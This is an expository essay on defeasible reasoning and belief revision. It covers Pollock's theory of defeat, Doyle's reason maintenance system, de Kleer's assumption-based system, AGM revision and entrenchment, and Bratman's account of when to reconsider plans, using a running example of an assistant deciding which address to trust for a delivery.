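Suppose someone in a windowless room trusts Jones and Smith equally. Jones tells them it is raining, and Smith tells them it is not. Each report rebuts the other, and Pollock and Gillies conclude that the listener should believe neither. They call this collective defeat. If the listener trusted Jones more, Jones's report would win.

Some AI researchers preferred to let a program choose at random between equally supported conclusions, arguing that an agent has to do something. Pollock (1994), in *Justification and Defeat*, accepts this for actions but not for beliefs. People who can't decide between two equally good picnic sites should just pick one. But a doctor with equal evidence for two diseases should not pick one to treat, because the wrong treatment could be far worse than waiting. An agent that had picked a belief at random could not tell these situations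 apart, since it would have no record of being unsure. Pollock would have the agent record the tie and then decide separately what to do about it. An assistant whose notes equally support Mill Street and Hill Street as the recipient's address could send a greetings card to either, but it should wait before sending the contract.

Pollock also denies that the order in which an agent builds its arguments can affect which ones win. This conflicts with Sklar's view that people may keep a hypothesis when they discover an equally well-supported rival.

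A large memory raises a related puzzle. Pollock points out that if colour vision is 99.9% reliable, at least one of any 10,000 colour judgements is almost certainly wrong. The same is true of 10,000 equally reliable notes in memory. If the near-certainty of an error somewhere in the set were a defeater for each judgement or note, almost no belief would be justified.

In a fair lottery with a million tickets, there is a strong reason to believe that each ticket will lose, but believing this of every ticket conflicts with the fact that one will win. Pollock treats this as collective defeat, so people should believe only that their ticket will probably lose. Someone who writes a careful book also has a good reason for each claim and a good reason to think there is a mistake somewhere, but Pollock thinks they may go on believing every claim. The cases differ because the last ticket must win if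 all the others lose, while the last claim may well be true if all the others are, since a mistake in the book is then less likely. Similarly, knowing that some of its notes are wrong doesn't give an assistant a defeater for the note about Mill Street.

Defeaters can have defeaters of their own. In one of Pollock's examples, an object looks red to an agent. The object then looks blue, which would normally be a reason to think that it had changed colour. But the agent also learns that it has put on blue-tinted glasses, which undercuts that reason, so the agent can go back to believing that the object is red. This is called reinstatement. Similarly, if the assistant receives a message that the office has moved and then discovers that a fraudster sent it, the belief about Mill Street is justified again. But the assistant can return to the old address only if it kept that address when the message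 arrived.

Loops are harder to deal with. Suppose Brown says that Smith is unreliable, and Smith says that Brown is. Whether to accept each accusation depends on whether to accept the other, so a program that works step by step can't settle either one first.

Pollock solves this by considering every consistent way of labelling the conclusions as defeated or undefeated. In a consistent labelling, a conclusion is undefeated exactly when everything it rests on is undefeated and everything that attacks it is defeated. This case has two such labellings, one in which Brown's accusation stands and one in which Smith's does. An agent should accept a conclusion only if it is undefeated in all of them, so it should accept neither accusation. If Smith adds that it is raining, the agent shouldn't accept that either, because it is defeated in the labelling where Brown's accusation stands. Brown's accusation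 can therefore block other conclusions even though the agent doesn't believe it. Pollock calls such a conclusion provisionally defeated, and an agent that forgot Brown's accusation would wrongly start to trust Smith about the weather.

This method gives an odd result when three witnesses call each other unreliable in a circle. No complete labelling is consistent, so Pollock's 1994 theory leaves the conclusions in the circle unlabelled. In Prakken and Horty's example, Albert says a suspect hit the victim and Donald denies it. If Albert and Bob call each other unreliable, an agent should believe neither Albert nor Donald about the suspect. But if Albert accuses Bob, Bob accuses Carole and Carole accuses Albert, then under the theory the agent should believe Donald. Pollock decided that the number of witnesses in the circle shouldn't matter, and revised the theory again in 2009.

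### How OSCAR looks for defeaters

OSCAR stores its arguments as a graph whose links show what supports each conclusion and what attacks it. One part of the program draws inferences, and another keeps track of which conclusions are defeated. According to *Epistemic Cognition*, a chapter of the program's manual, OSCAR reasons forwards from what it perceives and backwards from questions it is trying to answer. Those questions include whether its own conclusions have defeaters. For example, when it infers that an object is red, it also looks for arguments that the object is not red, or that its appearance is misleading.

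Pollock explains that an agent that can reason in first-order logic, the standard logic of statements about "all" and "some", cannot rule out all defeaters before drawing a conclusion. A defeater needs an argument to support it, and no procedure can always determine whether an argument for a given conclusion exists. OSCAR therefore draws its conclusions first and withdraws them if it later finds a defeater. It may do so because new information arrives or because it reasons further about information it already had. Pollock calls this kind of reasoning "doubly defeasible."

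In OSCAR, a belief is justified if it is undefeated by the arguments the program has built so far. It is warranted if it would remain undefeated once the program had built every argument its information allows. Pollock showed that, with suitably behaved rules, the program's beliefs approach the warranted ones. But the program may never be able to stop reasoning, so it has to act on whatever is currently justified.

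This definition doesn't specify how long an agent should look for defeaters before it acts. A program that stopped after a second could have more justified beliefs than one that looked for an hour, only because it had found fewer defeaters.

### How much must an agent look?

Evidentialists judge a belief only by the evidence the agent possesses, so for them an assistant that has heard nothing about a move has no defeater, even if it would have heard with a little more effort. Graham and Lyons count Pollock as an evidentialist but point out that he said little about what it takes to possess evidence.

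Responsibilists hold that the agent's past behavior also matters. In *The No Defeater Clause*, Graf (2025) discusses Pete, a stubborn physicist who presents a theory at a conference and pays so little attention to critics that he never hears a devastating objection. His belief in the theory seems unjustified, even though the objection is not part of his evidence. The evidentialists Earl Conee and Richard Feldman answer that such people have a moral or professional failing. Graf replies that ignoring critics is also a failing in how Pete forms beliefs, because it leaves him with worse evidence and less reliable beliefs.

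If agents can have a duty to look, that duty must have limits. Graf gives the example of an unopened letter about a friend's whereabouts. People should usually read a letter on their own desk, but they have no duty to read one on a colleague's desk, and they can't read one that is still at the post office. A message from the client in the assistant's own inbox is like a letter on one's own desk.

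Two of Graf's other cases concern evidence that someone already has. Caroline believes we taste sweetness mainly with the tip of the tongue. She learned this at school and has checked it in a textbook, but she has forgotten that a professor once told her it was a myth. Carl believes he saw his colleague Hao on campus. If he thought for a moment, he would remember hearing that Hao was about to go on holiday. With much more effort, he would also remember Hao saying that she had no holiday planned.

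Reliabilists, who hold that beliefs are justified when reliable processes produce them, can give a third answer. Graham and Lyons propose that an agent has a defeater for a belief when a suitable process available to the agent would probably lead it from its existing states to the conclusion that the belief is false or poorly supported. They add that defeat may come in degrees. Their example is Chuck, who believes that he has never owned a weapon but was once given throwing stars for his birthday. His belief loses most of its justification if he would remember them after three seconds' thought, but little if he would remember them only after long concentration and a reminder of ninja films.

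Applied to Graf's cases, the accounts disagree about whether each belief stays justified:

| Believer | Evidentialist | Responsibilist | Reliabilist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pete, who never heard the objection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Caroline, who can't recall the professor's remark | No | Yes | Mostly |
| Carl, who didn't stop to think | Yes | No | Barely |

An evidentialist could protect Caroline by not counting forgotten memories as evidence, but Graf points out that more cases would then be like Pete's, where the defeater lies outside the agent's evidence.

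The reliabilist answer suits an assistant with a searchable memory, because the assistant's operators can measure how often an ordinary search finds a relevant record. But it is unclear which records should count as sources of defeaters. Graham and Lyons exclude an unopened encyclopedia on a nearby shelf, since otherwise owning one would give people defeaters from every page. The assistant's notes are like Chuck's memories because it wrote them itself, but it has to open them, as it would an encyclopedia. Treating the notes like an encyclopedia would excuse an assistant that never searched them, so treating them as memories is more sensible.

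Graf's own proposal is stricter than presumptive justification. It counts a belief as undefeated only if the agent has evidence that all the relevant evidence, including any it hasn't seen, supports the belief on balance, and the belief is partly based on the agent's evidence for this. For example, a doctor who diagnoses a patient from a blood test should have some grounds for thinking that such tests are reliable and that she can read them. Graf argues this isn't too demanding, because the agent need not be aware of this evidence, and even children can have it. But an assistant with an unexplained address and no information about how it would learn of a move would fail the test.

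Whether hearing nothing counts as evidence depends on what the agent would have heard. The computer scientist Robert Moore pointed out that people sometimes draw conclusions about the world from their own lack of knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who concludes that they have no sister because they would know if they had one. Similarly, an assistant that receives all of a client's mail can infer that the office is still on Mill Street if no message mentions a move. If it sees only the messages that a colleague remembers to forward, the lack of news is much weaker evidence.

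## Must an agent record the reasons for its beliefs?

If the assistant learns that a directory contains made-up addresses, this defeats its belief about Mill Street only if it can connect that belief to the directory. Pollock's OSCAR could make this connection because it stored its arguments along with its conclusions. Other researchers thought keeping such records took more effort than it was worth. The best-known theory of belief revision describes an agent by what it believes and how reluctant it is to give up each belief, but leaves out how it formed those beliefs.

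### A program that keeps track of support

Jon Doyle built his reason maintenance system in 1979 as one component of a larger program. The rest of the program, called the reasoner, draws conclusions and reports each inference. The reason maintenance system stores the inferences and works out which conclusions currently have support.

Doyle describes the system in terms of nodes and reasons. A node stands for a belief or anything else the agent tracks, such as a plan. It is "in" if the agent currently accepts it and "out" if not. A node can be out without the agent believing it is false. If "the office is on Mill Street" and "the office is not on Mill Street" are both out, the agent has no opinion about whether the office is there.

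A reason has the form (inlist, outlist, consequent), where the consequent is the node it supports. The reason is valid when every node on its inlist is in and every node on its outlist is out, so the outlist contains the nodes that would defeat the inference. A reason with an empty outlist is monotonic, meaning that new beliefs cannot invalidate it while the nodes on its inlist stay in. If both lists are empty, the reason is always valid and its consequent is a premise.

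The assistant's delivery to Mill Street needs three reasons:

- ({}, {}, email): the assistant received an email that gives the address.
- ({email}, {bad source}, Mill Street): the email supports the address unless its source is unreliable.
- ({Mill Street}, {}, courier plan): the address supports sending the courier there.

The system looks for a legal state, which has to meet two conditions. If a reason is valid, its consequent must be in. If a node is in, there must be a non-circular argument for it that uses only valid reasons. With these three reasons, the only legal state has the email, the address and the plan in, and "bad source" out.

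The assistant then learns that the address came from the unreliable directory, and later finds an independent invoice that names Mill Street. Each time, the reasoner adds reasons and the system finds a new legal state:

| Event | Reasons added | Bad source | Mill Street | Courier plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email arrives | The three above | out | in | in |
| Source turns out to be unreliable | ({}, {}, bad source) | in | out | out |
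| Invoice turns up | ({}, {}, invoice) and ({invoice}, {}, Mill Street) | in | in | in |

When "bad source" comes in, the address loses its only valid reason, and the plan then loses its only valid reason too. The assistant doesn't have to search its memory for plans that mention the address. The system keeps the reason linking the address to the plan even while that reason is invalid, so when the invoice restores the address, the plan comes back without any new planning.

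The system can't detect a dependency that the reasoner never recorded. If the client's billing software had copied the address from the same directory, the reason based on the invoice should also have had "bad source" on its outlist, and the address should have stayed out.

The ban on circular arguments is useful for an agent that rereads its own notes. Suppose the assistant copies the address from its notes into its calendar and later copies it back. Each entry now supports the other. Without the ban, both could stay in after the email lost its credibility, but under Doyle's second condition both go out.

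Some sets of reasons allow more than one legal state. If a smudged label supports "Mill Street" unless "Hill Street" is in, and "Hill Street" unless "Mill Street" is in, then either address can be in, but not both. The system tries to pick the state that changes the fewest nodes, but only approximates it because the exact calculation is slow. An assistant that had already settled on Mill Street would therefore keep it, whereas Pollock would have it accept neither address.

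Other sets of reasons allow no legal state. If three witnesses in a circle each call the next unreliable, and we believe each witness unless we believe that witness's accuser, no assignment of "in" and "out" satisfies every reason. According to *An Assumption-based TMS* (de Kleer, 1986), loops like this could make Doyle's program run forever.

### Tracing a contradiction

The system has no information about what its nodes mean, so the reasoner has to mark which ones represent contradictions. Suppose the assistant has only the email, which it still trusts, and then finds a delivery receipt that puts the same office on Hill Street. It accepts "Hill Street" unless it has misread the receipt. The reasoner adds the justification ({Mill Street, Hill Street}, {}, contradiction), and the contradiction node becomes "in".

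Dependency-directed backtracking then traces the contradiction back to its assumptions, which are nodes that are in only because something on an outlist is out. In this example, the assumptions are the two addresses. The procedure picks one, say Mill Street, and defeats it by supplying a reason for a node on its outlist: ({email, Hill Street}, {}, bad source). Mill Street goes out, and so does the contradiction. If the assistant later finds that it misread the receipt, Hill Street goes out, the new reason fails and Mill Street comes back in.

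An older method, chronological backtracking, undoes the most recent choice first, even if that choice had nothing to do with the contradiction. De Kleer compares the methods on a small puzzle with three yes-or-no choices. Trying every combination takes 24 time-consuming calculations, and chronological backtracking takes 14. He counts eight of those 14 as easy to avoid. Dependency records prevent most of the waste because they show which choices caused a conflict and preserve results that don't depend on them.

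However, the repair in the Mill Street example goes further than the evidence supports. The assistant has learned only that two documents disagree, which is a rebutting defeater, but the system now marks "bad source" as in. If the assistant had accepted a phone number from the same email on the same condition, it would lose the phone number too. The outlist works as a list of undercutting defeaters, so the backtracking procedure has to record every conflict as a problem with the grounds for some belief. A designer could limit such losses by giving each reason its own exception, such as "the email is wrong about the address".

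The procedure also doesn't measure how strong the email and the receipt are as evidence. It never removes premises, so a contradiction that follows from premises alone remains. Doyle complains that many descriptions of his system wrongly credit it with keeping beliefs consistent, when it guarantees only that accepted nodes have support.

### Holding several views at once

Doyle's system works with one state at a time, so it can't easily compare two incompatible possibilities. De Kleer needed to do that for a program that found faults in electronic circuits. The program assumed that each component was working and predicted what the instruments should read. When the readings differed from the predictions, at least one assumption was wrong, and the program had to reason under several different sets of assumptions to find out which.

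De Kleer's assumption-based system gives each conclusion a label that lists the sets of assumptions sufficient to derive it. The system removes any set that contains a smaller sufficient set or leads to a contradiction. It stores the contradictory sets separately, as "nogoods", so that the program never explores them again.

In the Mill Street case, the assumptions might be that the email is right (E), the invoice is right (I) and the receipt is right (R). The label for Mill Street would be {E}, {I}, because either document is enough. The label for Hill Street would be {R}. The nogoods would be {E, R} and {I, R}. To see what it would lose by distrusting the email, the assistant could cross out every set that contained E and find that the invoice still supported Mill Street. It could also work out the price of a delivery to each address before deciding which address to believe.

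An agent can therefore use labels to find out what would follow if one of its sources were wrong, which it often needs to know. But labels take work to maintain, since 20 assumptions can combine in more than a million ways. De Kleer recommends his system for tasks that need many of the possible solutions, and says that a conventional system is better for finding just one. An assistant that only wants to deliver a contract may not need to know what depends on each of its documents.

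### A theory that leaves reasons out

The main alternative, AGM, is named after Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who founded it in *On the logic of theory change* (1985). It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of sentences, *K*, that contains all its own logical consequences. Nobody believes all the consequences of their beliefs, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* reports Isaac Levi's suggestion that the set contains what the agent is committed to believing.

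AGM has three operations:

- Expansion, *K* + *p*, adds the sentence *p* and everything that follows from *p* together with *K*. It removes nothing.
- Contraction, *K* ÷ *p*, removes *p* and as much else as is needed to stop *p* from following.
- Revision, *K* ∗ *p*, adds *p* and keeps the result consistent.

The Levi identity defines revision as contraction followed by expansion: *K* ∗ *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*. To accept that the office is not on Mill Street, the assistant first removes the belief that it is, then adds the new belief.

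Contraction, which means giving up a belief, is the difficult part. Suppose the assistant believes that the office is on Mill Street and that all of Mill Street is in the courier's cheap delivery zone. It then has to stop believing that the office is in that zone. It could give up its belief about the address, its belief about the zone, or both, and logic doesn't determine which.

The AGM method, called partial meet contraction, finds every largest subset of *K* that doesn't imply the unwanted sentence. It selects the best of these subsets and keeps only the beliefs they share. *Rational Belief Revision* (Doyle, 1990) explains why the two simpler options give bad results. If the agent always selects a single subset, accepting a sentence it had believed false can leave it with an opinion on every question, including those it had never considered. If it keeps only what all the subsets share,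 it can end up believing nothing except the new sentence and its consequences.

The theory doesn't say how to choose the best subsets. It sets out postulates, or conditions that any rational choice must satisfy. The basic ones for revision are these:

| Postulate | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Closure | The result contains everything that follows from it |
| Success | The result contains *p* |
| Inclusion | The result contains nothing beyond *K* + *p* |
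| Vacuity | If *K* doesn't contain ¬*p*, the result is exactly *K* + *p* |
| Consistency | The result is consistent if *p* is |
| Extensionality | Logically equivalent sentences have the same effect |

There are six similar postulates for contraction, and an operation satisfies them exactly when it is a partial meet contraction. Two supplementary postulates cover cases where an agent contracts or revises by "*p* and *q*".

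These operations suit an agent that is learning about an unchanging situation. If the assistant knows that either a book or a magazine is on a table, but not both, and then hears that the book is there, it should conclude that the magazine is not. It should not conclude this if it hears instead that someone has just put a book there. Researchers call belief change "updating" when the situation itself has changed, as when an office moves. One way to handle the move is to attach a time to each sentence, so that the assistant can still believe that the office was on Mill Street last week.

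### Entrenchment

Gärdenfors later proposed that an agent should rank its beliefs by epistemic entrenchment, roughly how much it would lose by giving each one up. For example, a law of nature is more entrenched than a single observation because it explains more. When an agent has to give up a belief, it should choose the least entrenched one.

The ranking has to satisfy five rules. It must be transitive. If *p* entails *q*, then *q* is at least as entrenched as *p*, because an agent can't give up *q* and still hold *p*. The conjunction "*p* and *q*" is as entrenched as its less entrenched part, since losing either part is enough to lose the whole. Sentences the agent doesn't believe are at the bottom, and only logical truths are at the top. Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that a contraction satisfies the full set of AGM postulates if and only if it is based on such a ranking.

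In *The dynamics of belief systems* (1990), Gärdenfors argued that this ranking can replace recorded reasons. Doyle recounts Gärdenfors's example. An agent believes that it is raining (*r*), that if it is raining, Oscar is wearing his hat (*r* → *h*), and that Oscar is wearing his hat (*h*). The agent then stops believing that it is raining. Should it still believe that Oscar is wearing his hat?

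The answer depends on two other sentences in the agent's belief set:

- *r* ∨ ¬*h*: if Oscar is wearing his hat, it is raining.
- *r* ∨ *h*: if it isn't raining, Oscar is wearing his hat anyway.

Both sentences follow from *r*, and together they imply *r*, so the agent has to give up at least one of them. If rain is Oscar's only reason for wearing a hat, the first sentence is more entrenched and the agent gives up the second. It must also give up *h*, because *h* implies the second sentence. If Oscar wears his hat in all weathers, the second sentence is more entrenched. The agent keeps it, and together with *r* → *h* it implies that Oscar is wearing his hat.

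The ranking gives the right answer in both cases without recording that the belief about the hat was based on the belief about the rain. But someone had to rank the two sentences correctly, which seems to require knowing why Oscar wears a hat.

### Where AGM goes wrong

The most disputed AGM postulate is recovery, one of the six for contraction. It requires that if an agent removes a belief and then adds it back, the agent regains everything it lost. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. They learn that the book is a novel, so they stop believing that she had any children. Then a reliable source tells them that she had a child. Under recovery, they must again believe that she had both a son and a daughter.

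This happens because the original belief set contained the sentence "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son", which follows from her having had a son. The sentence doesn't help imply that she had a child, so the contraction leaves it in place. But the reader's only reason to believe it was the novel. A system with dependency records would have withdrawn it along with the belief about the son.

Agents with the same beliefs may also need to change them in different ways. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal MP, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs independently. Bob's belief about Ms Smith depends on his belief that she will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When both learn that the party will oppose the subsidy, Abe still expects her to vote for it,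 but Bob now expects her not to.

AGM can describe this by giving Abe and Bob different rules for selecting subsets. A more direct solution is to represent each of them by a belief base, a smaller set that contains only the beliefs they hold independently. A belief that no longer follows from the base disappears automatically. Recovery doesn't hold for belief bases either, so they avoid the trouble with Cleopatra. But belief bases still don't show which basic beliefs came from the same email.

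Pollock and Gillies make the more radical objection that "revise *K* by *p*" isn't a well-defined instruction. Suppose the assistant has to add the sentence "the office is not on Mill Street". If it learned this from an announcement that the office had moved, it should keep trusting the phone number in the original email. If it learned it from the client's complaint that the email was full of mistakes, it should doubt the phone number too. The starting beliefs and the new sentence are the same in both cases, but the right results differ.

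Pollock and Gillies show that an agent would lose almost all its beliefs if it tried to avoid the problem by keeping only those that survive every possible way of learning *p*. For any ordinary belief *q*, one way to learn *p* is to learn that *q* is false and that if *q* is false then *p* is true, so the agent would have to give up *q*. They conclude that an agent should add a whole argument for *p* to its existing network of arguments, and then work out again which conclusions stand.

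AGM would require the assistant to keep the phone number even if, as a defender of AGM might suggest, the assistant added everything it learned, including the complaint. The complaint is logically consistent with the number's being right, so vacuity requires the assistant to keep the number. The belief set could also contain sentences such as "the phone number came from that email", but these would be dependency records in another form, and they wouldn't be enough to let the assistant drop the number.

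Pollock and Gillies also reject the success postulate. A person who knows that they are hallucinating can see pink elephants without coming to believe in them. This objection is easier to answer, because researchers have developed versions of AGM that can reject new information. In one, the agent protects a core of beliefs and rejects any sentence that conflicts with them. These versions help the assistant ignore a fraudulent message about an office move, but they don't help it notice that a true message undermines its other beliefs.

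The trouble with vacuity also arises without undercutting. In *Belief revision normalized*, Goodman and Salow describe someone who draws balls with replacement from a bag that contains either five red and five black balls or six red and four black. After enough draws, the person can reasonably believe that the bag has more red balls. The draw that first justifies this belief must be red. If the next ball is black, the person should stop believing that the bag is biased, even though a black ball is no surprise, since the red-biased bag produces one 40% of the time.

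Each red ball multiplies the odds in favour of the red-biased bag by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, and each black ball multiplies them by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. One of each multiplies them by 0.96, so the person has slightly weaker evidence than before the red ball that led them to believe the bag was red-biased. If they started with even odds and needed a probability of 90% to believe this, 13 red balls in a row would take them to 91.5%, and a black ball would bring them back to 89.5%. Goodman and Salow reach the same conclusion about the bag, though they don't define belief by such a threshold, because it can lead to inconsistent beliefs.

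The black ball was compatible with everything the person believed, so under AGM they should have kept all their beliefs. Goodman and Salow also argue that people may sometimes have to change their beliefs even when they learn something they already believed. They think only one of the five AGM principles they test holds without exception: learning something one already believed should never make one reverse an opinion. They suggest that researchers stop looking for exceptionless laws of belief revision and instead seek idealisations that work for particular kinds of case.

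An agent's evidence, which accumulates, is distinct from the beliefs it bases on that evidence. An assistant that recorded "most balls in the bag are red" and discarded the tally of draws couldn't tell whether to change its mind after one black ball or after 50. Doyle's system would record that the belief rested on some draws, but that wouldn't help much, since the assistant would also need to know how strongly those draws supported the belief.

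### Is it worth the cost?

Gärdenfors made three objections to systems like Doyle's. The first is that people don't keep track of their reasons as these systems do. They rarely remember why they believe something, and, as in the experiment with the invented firefighters, they often keep a belief after losing the evidence for it. Doyle replies that he was trying to build useful programs, not models of people. He adds that a system can record reasons without always using them. He and Michael Wellman had designed one in 1990 that consulted its records only when this seemed convenient.

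The objection about cost is more serious for an engineer. Gärdenfors called it "intellectually extremely costly" to keep track of where beliefs come from, and thought the benefits much smaller. People rarely have to withdraw a justification, he argued, so most beliefs will stay justified whether or not anyone keeps records. Doyle points out that Gärdenfors offered no analysis of the costs, either of reason maintenance or of his own method. Doyle's own estimates are as follows:

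| Method | Time needed to revise beliefs |
|---|---|
| Recorded reasons, all monotonic | At worst cubic in the number of beliefs that the reasons mention |
| Recorded reasons, some with outlists | At most exponential in that number |
| Entrenchment ranking that never changes | At worst exponential in the size of the belief base |
| Entrenchment ranking that changes | No precise estimate |

Doubling the number of beliefs multiplies the worst-case time by eight if growth is cubic, while adding a single belief can double it if growth is exponential. Doyle also argues that a ranking containing all the information in a set of reasons would have to change whenever the reasons did, so keeping it up to date would take roughly as much work as updating the reasons.

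These figures show that recording reasons doesn't take an unusual amount of computation, though it may still take a lot. The cubic figure covers only reasons that nothing can defeat. An agent that tracks defeaters needs outlists, and Doyle's worst case with outlists is no better than the worst case for a fixed ranking. In practice, much depends on how interconnected the reasons are. In the Mill Street example, no outlist forms part of a loop, so the system can settle the nodes one after another.

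Gärdenfors's claim that justifications rarely fail is also less likely to hold for an assistant that acts on other people's messages than for a person's general knowledge. Wang and colleagues ran simulations in which security advisories revoked keys. An agent that stored dependencies avoided almost all the errors while making fewer checks than one that verified everything.

An entrenchment ranking is also harder to supply than a record of reasons. When the assistant infers an address from an email, it can record that step as a reason. To maintain a ranking, it would have to place the address above or below everything else it believes. It might prefer recent information to old and signed contracts to emails, but these preferences conflict when the contract is old and the email is new. Doyle compares combining such preferences to combining votes, and proves that no general method can satisfy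 every reasonable condition for doing so.

Gärdenfors's remaining objection is that recorded reasons are redundant, because an agent can recover them from its entrenchment ranking. He took a definition from Wolfgang Spohn, in which *p* is a reason for *q* if the agent would lose *q* whenever it gave up *p*. Doyle notes that this fails when a belief has more than one reason. If the email and the invoice both support Mill Street, the assistant would keep the address after giving up either one, so by this definition neither document is a reason for it. Gärdenfors admitted that the definition also allows beliefs to be reasons for each other in a circle, and he hoped someone would find a better definition.

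Doyle suggests the translation may work better in the other direction. An agent could count *q* as at least as entrenched as *p* if removing every reason for *q* would also remove *p*. He doesn't claim to have shown that this captures everything in Gärdenfors's theory. He also thinks the two approaches have more in common than their defenders suppose.

### The presumption as a recorded reason

Doyle's most useful reply is that his critics use "conservatism" in two senses. Gärdenfors means changing as little as possible, which Doyle's system also tries to do. Harman means keeping a belief until there is a special reason to stop, which appears to conflict with a system that drops any belief that lacks support.

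Doyle removes the conflict by treating the absence of a challenge as a reason. The first time a belief α comes in, the program adds this:

({}, {"α has been directly challenged"}, α)

The inlist is empty, so the belief needs no other support and stays in until the node on the outlist comes in. A reason maintenance system can thus express presumptive justification in a single line. The assistant could forget the email and still have a valid reason for its belief about Mill Street.

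A message that the office has moved directly challenges the address. News that the directory is unreliable doesn't mention Mill Street, so on a literal reading it isn't a direct challenge. When "bad source" comes in, the reason based on the email fails, as it should, but the added presumption is still valid. The assistant would therefore go on believing the address after learning that its only evidence was worthless, just as the students kept their beliefs about the firefighters.

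The remedy is to add another reason: ({bad source}, {}, "Mill Street has been directly challenged"). The news about the directory then disables the presumption as well. The invoice still supports the address if it is available; otherwise the address goes out, as Harman's own rule of positive undermining requires.

The assistant can add this further reason only if it knows that the address came from the email. So although the presumption lets an agent keep a belief without remembering its source, the agent needs some record of the source to respond to undercutting defeaters. Without one, it can respond only to information about the belief itself.

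The record can be much smaller than the one Harman thought impossible to keep. To withdraw the address when the email loses credibility, the assistant needs only a link from "Mill Street" to that email. The link doesn't have to include the email's text or the assistant's reasons for trusting it, although the assistant would need those to judge how much a particular doubt about the email should matter.

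## When should an agent reconsider a plan?

A dependency record lets an agent withdraw a plan when a belief the plan depends on turns out to be false, but it doesn't help when a better option turns up. Suppose the assistant has booked a van to take the contract to Mill Street on Thursday, and then sees an advertisement for a cheaper bicycle courier. The address is still right and the van is still coming, so every recorded reason for the plan remains valid. The assistant has to decide separately whether to reconsider the plan, and it has to do this each time a new option appears.

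### Why plans resist reconsideration

The philosopher Michael Bratman developed the best-known account of why people should usually not reconsider their plans. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman (1992) gives two reasons to plan ahead instead of deciding everything at the last moment. Deliberation takes time, so it helps to do some in advance. People also need to coordinate with each other and with their own later actions. In his example, he plans to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. His wife can then arrange to meet him, and he only has to work out how to get to the airport. He doesn't consider the afternoon limousine, because he has already planned to see a friend then.

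A plan would not serve its purposes if its owner kept reconsidering it, so Bratman makes keeping it the default. Donald Davidson had compared an intention to an interim report on what currently seems best. On that view, people would have no reason to stick to an intention once their view of the situation changed. Bratman thinks this overlooks the drawbacks of changing course. Someone who has chosen the theatre over a piano concert might find that the tickets cost more than expected, or learn on the way that a string quartet is playing nearby. If they stopped to think, they might choose the quartet. But stopping would take time and could upset their other arrangements, and the quartet might not be enough of an improvement to justify that. So it can be reasonable to carry out a plan that one would have dropped on reflection.

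The presumption for plans differs from the presumption for beliefs. A plan that is slightly worse than the best alternative may still be the right one to carry out, but a false belief is false however much effort it takes to check. If the assistant has the wrong address, that effort can only excuse it for not checking.

People can't always work out whether reconsidering a plan is worthwhile, because that would use up the time that planning saves. They mostly rely on habits instead. Bratman judges a habit by how well it serves a person's aims in the long run, including through its effect on other people, who are more willing to arrange lunch with someone who rarely cancels.

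He also limits the default. People must reconsider if they come to believe that they can't do what they planned. They must also reconsider if a change would obviously be worth the trouble, unless they have a reason to distrust their own judgement. He thinks that without this second requirement, people would be worshipping their habits.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle tests that requirement. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight, they intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make them sick for a while. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon drinking would only make them sick. But a person who expects to change their mind can't sincerely form the intention. Edward McClennen recommends a policy of sticking to such plans, since people who have it get the money. Bratman replies that anyone who thinks about it in the afternoon will see that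 drinking does them no good, and should reconsider.

However, Bratman suggests that the designer of a machine may install whatever policy works best overall, even one that makes no exception for obvious cases. The designer reasons about the policy and the machine only follows it, so neither has to justify a rule and then refuse to apply the same reasoning to a particular act. This division is less clear for a language model, which can also reason about whether its policy makes sense in a given case.

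### A filter and an override

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned the theory into a design for a program. One part of the program proposes ways to fill in unfinished plans, and another proposes options when it detects a change in the world. The agent then filters all the options. It considers those that are compatible with its current plans and normally discards the rest without further thought.

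An override runs alongside the filter and lists conditions under which a conflicting option still deserves attention. For the assistant, one condition might be that a courier saves at least $20. When an option meets a condition, the agent weighs it against the existing plan and may still keep the plan.

The filter has to use much less computation than full deliberation, or it would save nothing. It might only check whether two actions overlap in time and place. Bratman and colleagues accept that a fast filter will sometimes let through options that conflict with the plan and sometimes block options that don't.

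They call an agent cautious when a conflicting option triggers the override and bold when it doesn't. Either can be a mistake. Their example is a robot called Rosie, which sets out to fix a computer display by replacing its picture tube and brings a new tube along. What Rosie finds on arrival determines whether reconsidering the plan is worthwhile:

| | Reconsidering is worth the cost | Reconsidering is not worth the cost |
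|---|---|---|
| Override fires (cautious) | Someone had turned the contrast down. Rosie turns it up and doesn't need the new tube. | The old tube is repairable. After a complicated comparison, Rosie either chooses a slightly better repair or replaces the tube as planned. |
| Override doesn't fire (bold) | There is a slightly better spare tube, and comparing it with the new one would have been easy. | The spare tube is worse, or it is slightly better but the comparison would have kept Rosie from important work. |

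The robot Rosie acts well in the top left and bottom right cases. In the bottom right, Rosie may end up using the inferior tube, but Bratman and colleagues don't count this as a fault, because the effort of finding out and switching would have outweighed the benefit.

No override can entirely avoid both wasted deliberation and missed opportunities. It would have to fire only when reconsidering would lead to a worthwhile change, which means predicting the result of deliberation, and the agent could then adopt the new option without deliberating. Designers therefore have to choose which mistake they prefer. If picture tubes are expensive, Rosie should reconsider whenever there is another way to fix the display, although this will sometimes waste time. If two kinds of tube are almost the same, Rosie should ignore the choice between them, even if that occasionally means missing the better one.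 Bratman and colleagues add that an agent might adjust its own override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities.

### Bold and cautious agents

Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, ran simulations in a version of Tileworld to find out which mistake is worse. Tileworld is a grid on which holes appear and disappear while an agent tries to score points by filling them. In the original 1990 game, the agent pushed tiles into the holes, but in many later versions it only has to reach them.

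Kinny and Georgeff's agents reconsidered their plans on a schedule, with no override. A cautious agent reconsidered at every clock tick, a bold agent only after finishing its current plan, and an intermediate agent after a fixed number of ticks. Cariani (2024) reports in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents* that bold agents did best when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time on deliberation, and that cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

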